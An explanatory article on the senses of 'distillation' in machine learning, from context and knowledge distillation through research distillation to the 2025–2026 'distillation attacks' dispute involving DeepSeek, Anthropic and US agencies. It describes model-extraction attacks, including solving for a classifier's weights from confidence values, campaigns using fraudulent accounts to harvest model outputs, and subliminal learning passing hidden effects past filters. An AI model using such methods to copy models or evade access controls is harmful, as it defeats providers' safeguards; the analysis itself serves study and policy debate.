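Here C is the prompt, X is a piece of ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, which is given X without C. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they match. It differs from the cross-entropy that Hinton and colleagues used only by an amount that does not depend on the student. Context distillation is therefore knowledge distillation with soft targets, at a temperature of 1. The student can start with the same weights as the teacher, so at first they differ only in that the teacher's input includes the prompt. In that case the student is as large as the teacher, and only the input is shorter.

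Askell and colleagues used a model with 52 billion parameters as the teacher. They gave it the prompt, ran it on a mixture of general text and material from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and stored its probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position, combining all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size, down to 13 million parameters, on these probabilities. Only the largest student was a copy of the teacher. The smaller ones underwent context distillation and ordinary knowledge distillation together, so their results do not isolate the effect of removing the prompt.

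The distilled models did about as well as models with the prompt on many of the tests. In one test, a model had to prefer the better answer in each of about 200 pairs written by the researchers. Prompting and distillation both slightly reduced the models' ability to predict the last word of a passage. People who chatted with the models preferred the prompted version to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

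Both methods also reduced toxic language, by similar amounts in the larger models. Some of the reduction may be due to the wording of the test. When testing the two methods, the researchers placed each sentence to be completed inside a request for help finishing it in a non-toxic way, but they did not do this for the original model.

In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell and colleagues presented the technique as a general way for models to learn. They used it to train the effects of instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning into a model. For reasoning, the teacher writes out its working before answering, and the student learns to answer directly. They expected the method to become more useful as models got better at using prompts and as tasks came with longer descriptions.

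The subliminal learning experiments of 2025 and 2026 use nearly the same setup, with the instruction about cats as the prompt, but the student learns from sampled text instead of probabilities. Askell and colleagues wanted the student to learn the prompt's whole effect, whereas in the later experiments some of the effect reached the student despite a filter meant to block it. A developer who distils a long prompt may therefore train in effects that nobody can see in the training text.

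If adding a prompt counts as amplification, context distillation is one round of the IDA loop. The comparison works best for step-by-step reasoning, where the teacher spends extra computation on each question and the student learns to answer without it. It works less well for the polite-assistant prompt, which mostly selects behaviour the model could already produce. A second round with the same prompt would probably add little. Askell and colleagues suspected that prompts might never take a model beyond the performance in its training data. They did suggest applying context distillation repeatedly, but to give a model something like a long-term memory or a "pseudo-identity" rather than to make it more capable each time.

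### Research distillation

Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher and one of the Anthropic paper's many co-authors, had earlier helped give "distillation" a meaning unrelated to training models. In *Research Debt* (2017), he and Shan Carter compare reaching the frontier of a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. They argue that much of the climb is unnecessary, because researchers publish ideas in a rough state and leave every reader to work out what they mean. They call the accumulated extra work "research debt", by analogy with the debt programmers run up by writing code in a hurry, and they call its opposite "research distillation". They do not explain why they chose the word "distillation" or mention the training method.

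The argument rests on a calculation. Suppose N researchers all need to understand one another's work. Each spends a hours explaining their own ideas and b hours understanding each colleague's, or a + b(N − 1) hours in total. As the group grows, understanding colleagues' work takes up most of that time. In a group of 101 people, if everyone spent ten more hours writing and this saved each of their readers one hour, each person would save a hundred hours of reading.

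Olah and Carter argue that distilling an idea well often means transforming it, with better notation or a new abstraction, and not just polishing its presentation. This can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they don't think a field can hand the work to non-experts. They believe many researchers would like to do it, but that it offers no career path and few people regard it as a real contribution.

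The essay appeared in Distill, a journal that published clear explanations of machine learning, with interactive diagrams that a PDF can't provide. In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break (Distill, 2021). They had become less sure that running a journal was better than encouraging authors to self-publish, and the volunteers who ran it were burning out. Distill's website now gives its dates as 2016 to 2021 and describes the hiatus as indefinite.

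By then people working on AI alignment had taken up the word. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a post by Raemon on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, defines distillation as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand, and quotes Olah's essay. In April 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *Call For Distillers*. He argued that many alignment researchers write poorly, and that writing takes up the time of even those who do it well. He had published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took so long.

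Wentworth described two jobs for distillers. An independent distiller studies published work and explains it, as Rob Miles does in his videos. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, as Mark Xu had done for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Both must be able to invent examples and find the intuitive story behind a mathematical argument.

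Some readers disliked the term because distilling a liquid concentrates it, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof is usually longer than the proof, with added examples and diagrams. One suggested that "dilution" would be more accurate. The objection is sound if distilling means shortening, but Olah and Carter used the word for work that makes an idea easier to understand, whatever its length.

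Several distillation projects followed, including a contest for students and a study group described in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*. The volunteers behind an introductory website ran an *AISafety.info Distillation Hackathon*, where people could practise writing about AI safety and win prizes. A later reviewer of Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* thought some of the distillations were great but many were mediocre, and admitted to flinching at "distillation" in a title. The reviewer noted that writing up a subject is a natural way to learn it, so most of the people producing distillations were not yet good at it.

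Wentworth came to think that his post had missed the main bottleneck. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* criticised the post, and he broadly agreed in a comment. He added that paying for good explanations could make sense even if few people can write them, because funders should find those few unusually easy to identify.

In the alignment community, "a distillation" is now a kind of document, often a beginner's summary of someone else's work. The word has a similar sense elsewhere. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) discusses research debt and how new interfaces and technologies could make research easier to understand.

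A single text can use "distillation" in several senses. *Iterated Distillation-Amplification, Gato, and Proto-AGI*, a 2022 forum post, opens by calling itself a "joint distillation", meaning a rewritten explanation, of Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's IDA proposal and DeepMind's paper on Gato. Gato is a single network that learned to play video games, caption images and control a robot arm by imitating recordings of many specialist models. A few paragraphs later, "distillation" means the step in IDA that trains a faster model. The post then calls Gato "fundamentally a distiller" because it combines the specialist models' skills in one network, a sense closer to knowledge distillation.

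The third meaning also appears in the post's argument that IDA works in practice, which cites AlphaGo Zero and adds that developers can distil language models into smaller ones. Shrinking a model shows that a student can keep much of its teacher's ability, but it is no evidence that repeated rounds of amplification and distillation will produce a more capable system, let alone an aligned one. The post does include the caveat that nobody knows whether either step can preserve alignment.

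The post's title ends with the label "Re-Explained", which its writer said made a little more sense than "distillation". A commenter preferred "distillation", because "re-explanation" suggests that the writer has explained the subject before and is trying again. The writer also called the post "this distillation" in another reply.

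## The DeepSeek dispute and "distillation attacks"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On problems from a well-known mathematics competition, R1 scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI then said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, applying researchers' term for ways of training a model to something a competitor had done without permission. A year later, Anthropic was writing of "distillation attacks".

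### R1 as student and as teacher

R1's release involved distillation in two ways, only one of which was in dispute. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on text from OpenAI's models, which would make R1 a student. DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher, training six smaller models on its answers and publishing them with "Distill" in their names.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the model, describes how DeepSeek trained these six. The training set contained 804,745 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens, or some 4.3 billion tokens in all. More than 600,000 were worked solutions to mathematics, coding, science and logic problems. To produce them, the researchers had the teacher, a version of R1 partway through training, attempt each problem several times, and kept only the correct, readable attempts. The remaining examples covered tasks such as writing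 and translation. DeepSeek also used these examples to train R1 itself.

The students were existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They learned only from the text, so this was training on sampled outputs. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
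|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled from R1 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did worse at science and coding. The two Qwen 32B rows are more informative. One model learned from R1's answers. The other started from the same size of base model and went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, earning rewards for its own correct answers. The distilled model scored much higher on all three tests. A rival can therefore gain a lot, fairly cheaply, by training on a strong reasoning model's written solutions. This makes OpenAI's allegation plausible, but it is not evidence that the allegation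 is true.

In response to the allegation, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath R1, learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

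Outsiders can't check this, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper. Stanford CRFM, which scores AI companies on disclosure, also found in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that DeepSeek had not fully explained how it acquired the data it used to turn V3 into R1.

### What a copier can learn from text

If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's answers, it was not using the 2015 method, which needs soft targets. A chatbot customer usually receives only the tokens that the model picked. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers could recover the probabilities for a short reply, but not for a long solution to a hard problem, because the replies soon diverge and leave almost no repeated sequences to count.

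Some services return probabilities for the few most likely tokens. But models from different companies usually divide text into different tokens, so the teacher's probabilities don't correspond to the student's. The student then has to be trained on the teacher's sampled outputs, which was enough for the models distilled from R1.

Security researchers already had a name for copying a model through its public interface. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied "model extraction attacks", in which someone who can only send inputs and read outputs tries to build a model that gives the same output on nearly every input. Their best attacks relied on the confidence value that commercial services then returned with each answer. For a simple kind of classifier, logistic regression, that value is

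p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x is a list of d input values, w is a list of d weights, and β is a constant. It follows that ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs and reads off the confidence values can almost always solve for every weight, and so obtain an exact copy. Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds. (They had trained the victim themselves, in their own account.)

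They also tried attacks that used only the class the model chose, without its confidence value. For several kinds of model, the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Withholding confidence values therefore slows copying but doesn't prevent it, and companies that sell text generated by models are in much the same position.

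Model extraction resembles the conduct that OpenAI alleged, but the aim is different. An extractor wants a model equivalent to the original, whereas a rival company wants its own model to gain certain skills, even if the two models differ in other ways. The 2016 term "model extraction" also implies an adversary. "Distillation" did not, because the teacher's owner usually did the distilling.

### From allegation to "attack"

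According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon after R1 appeared. In February 2026 it sent a memo about them to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. The Reuters article *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026) describes distillation as having an established model judge a newer model's answers. That is one loose use of the word, and it leaves out training the newer model on the older model's text.

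Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

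The campaigns mostly sought Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic also counted requests that had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, so its sense of "distillation" includes using a model as a judge. It conceded that a single prompt may look harmless, but it considered many similar prompts, all aimed at one capability that is valuable for training, to be the mark of an attack. Anthropic was highly confident that it had identified the right companies, and said that other firms had in some cases seen the same actors. It published its conclusions but not the underlying records.

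Anthropic gave three reasons for concern. Competitors can acquire a capability for a fraction of what it cost to develop. Their models are unlikely to keep American companies' safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. And copying undermines US export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic supports. The point about safeguards is reasonable, because a student trained on answers about coding gets no examples of refusal. Subliminal learning, which works mainly between versions of the same model, would probably not pass on Claude's caution to a rival's model. But a developer can add safeguards with later training, and training without distillation doesn't guarantee them either.

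US officials then took up the accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department had asked its diplomats to raise concerns abroad about the "extraction and distillation" of American models, a phrase that combines the security term with the training term. In written testimony to the House committee that had received OpenAI's memo, Mahmood listed espionage and "distillation attacks" among the ways of stealing American AI.

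American companies had also been distilling one another's models to some extent. Interconnects quotes an exchange from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil other AI companies. When pressed on whether that meant yes, he said "Partly".

In July the accusations extended to Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains the Chinese government's first direct response. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It argued that distillation is widespread in both countries and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

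On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". MeriTalk lists the six companies the agencies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. China rejected the claims the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported.

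Reuters reported on distillation in China in November. For AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. They also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though the government documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

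### Use, permission and deception

An accusation of distillation can raise four separate questions: whether a developer trained on another company's outputs, whether doing so broke that company's terms of service, whether the developer gained access by deception, and how much of the resulting model's ability came from those outputs. Answering yes to any one of the first three doesn't settle the others.

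For example, in a November 2024 paper included in the Reuters review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They openly used OpenAI's outputs, but it is less clear whether they broke OpenAI's terms, which restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. AsiaOne reports no deception in this case. V3-Base is a different case, because a company that crawls web pages where other people have posted ChatGPT's answers is using OpenAI's outputs without having signed up for OpenAI's service.

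Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that AI companies have largely not enforced their bans on using outputs to build competing products. Before the Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent example of a company losing access. Distillation itself is not illegal, although US officials have argued that some of this conduct could amount to theft of intellectual property.

Anthropic's charge of fraudulent accounts is the most serious of these and has the least to do with distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so anyone who used a false identity to get access deceived the company, whether or not they later trained a model. Lambert argues on these grounds that the conduct should be called "jailbreaking or abuse". He worries that the phrase "distillation attack" will stigmatize a technique that academics and small companies rely on. The Olmo models he helps build at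 Ai2 learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and he says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones.

Anthropic had tried to prevent that confusion by calling distillation "widely used and legitimate" in its post and pointing out that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Lambert quotes the passage and calls it clever, but objects that it doesn't explain how often the illicit kind involves hacking or false identities. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic mentions the fraudulent accounts in the post's second sentence. His criticism of the label is stronger, because people repeat a label without the paragraph that qualifies it. Just Security, for example, describes DeepSeek employees getting around access restrictions and harvesting OpenAI's outputs as "a process known as knowledge distillation", although evading restrictions was not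 part of the method Hinton and his colleagues described.

Lambert's own term has a drawback too. "Abuse" also covers opening false accounts to write spam, so it doesn't specify what the AI companies most object to, which is a competitor using their models' answers to build its own models. "Unauthorised distillation" would describe the act without condemning the technique.

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation is a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. The Chinese officials were right about the technique, but that does not answer a complaint about fraudulent accounts. Caixin Global (2026) describes the American complaint as one about the volume and precise targeting of the Chinese campaigns. American officials do not generally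 object to distillation itself.

The choice of words matters most if it ends up in law. Lambert reported that a bill on the subject had moved out of a committee in Congress, that an executive order called for action, and that members of Congress were scrutinising American companies that build on Chinese models. He doubts that any law would ban open models outright, but fears one vague enough to scare people away from Chinese open models. A law against training on another company's outputs might affect Ai2 and Nvidia, and could also apply to xAI, while a law against gaining access by fraud would not affect Ai2 or Nvidia. China's commerce ministry appealed to the same worry in the statement translated by CSET, noting that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

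### How much distillation explains

The three US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic claimed more cautiously that Chinese advances depend on distillation "in significant part". Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed with the official and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of these sources offered a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

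R1's training is the best-documented case, and it gives some support to both sides. Before building R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers in a set format. Its score on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage used no worked examples, so copied solutions can't have produced the rise directly.

OpenAI's answers could have helped indirectly. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that reinforcement learning of this kind works only if the model already reaches the right answer some of the time. V3-Base may have done so partly because its training data included OpenAI's answers from the web. Guo and colleagues tried to rule this out with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. Reinforcement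 learning alone brought it to 22.3% on the same competition, while the ordinary fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. So models can learn to reason this way without leaked examples. But this was one small model that scored far lower than R1-Zero, so the result can't show how much OpenAI's answers helped V3-Base.

The size of the later campaigns doesn't show how much distillation helped either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are fewer than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train R1's students, while MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times that number. But an exchange might be a long worked solution or a one-line grade, and Anthropic does not report how much any model improved as a result. The published evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress, but R1's students gained so much from a few hundred thousand solutions that it would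 be a mistake to dismiss distillation as minor.

Heavy use of distillation may also hold a company back. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Lambert passes on a similar argument from the investor Kevin Xu, who says that if Chinese companies are addicted to distillation, they will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. If Washington cuts them off, the policy may backfire by forcing them to learn those techniques.
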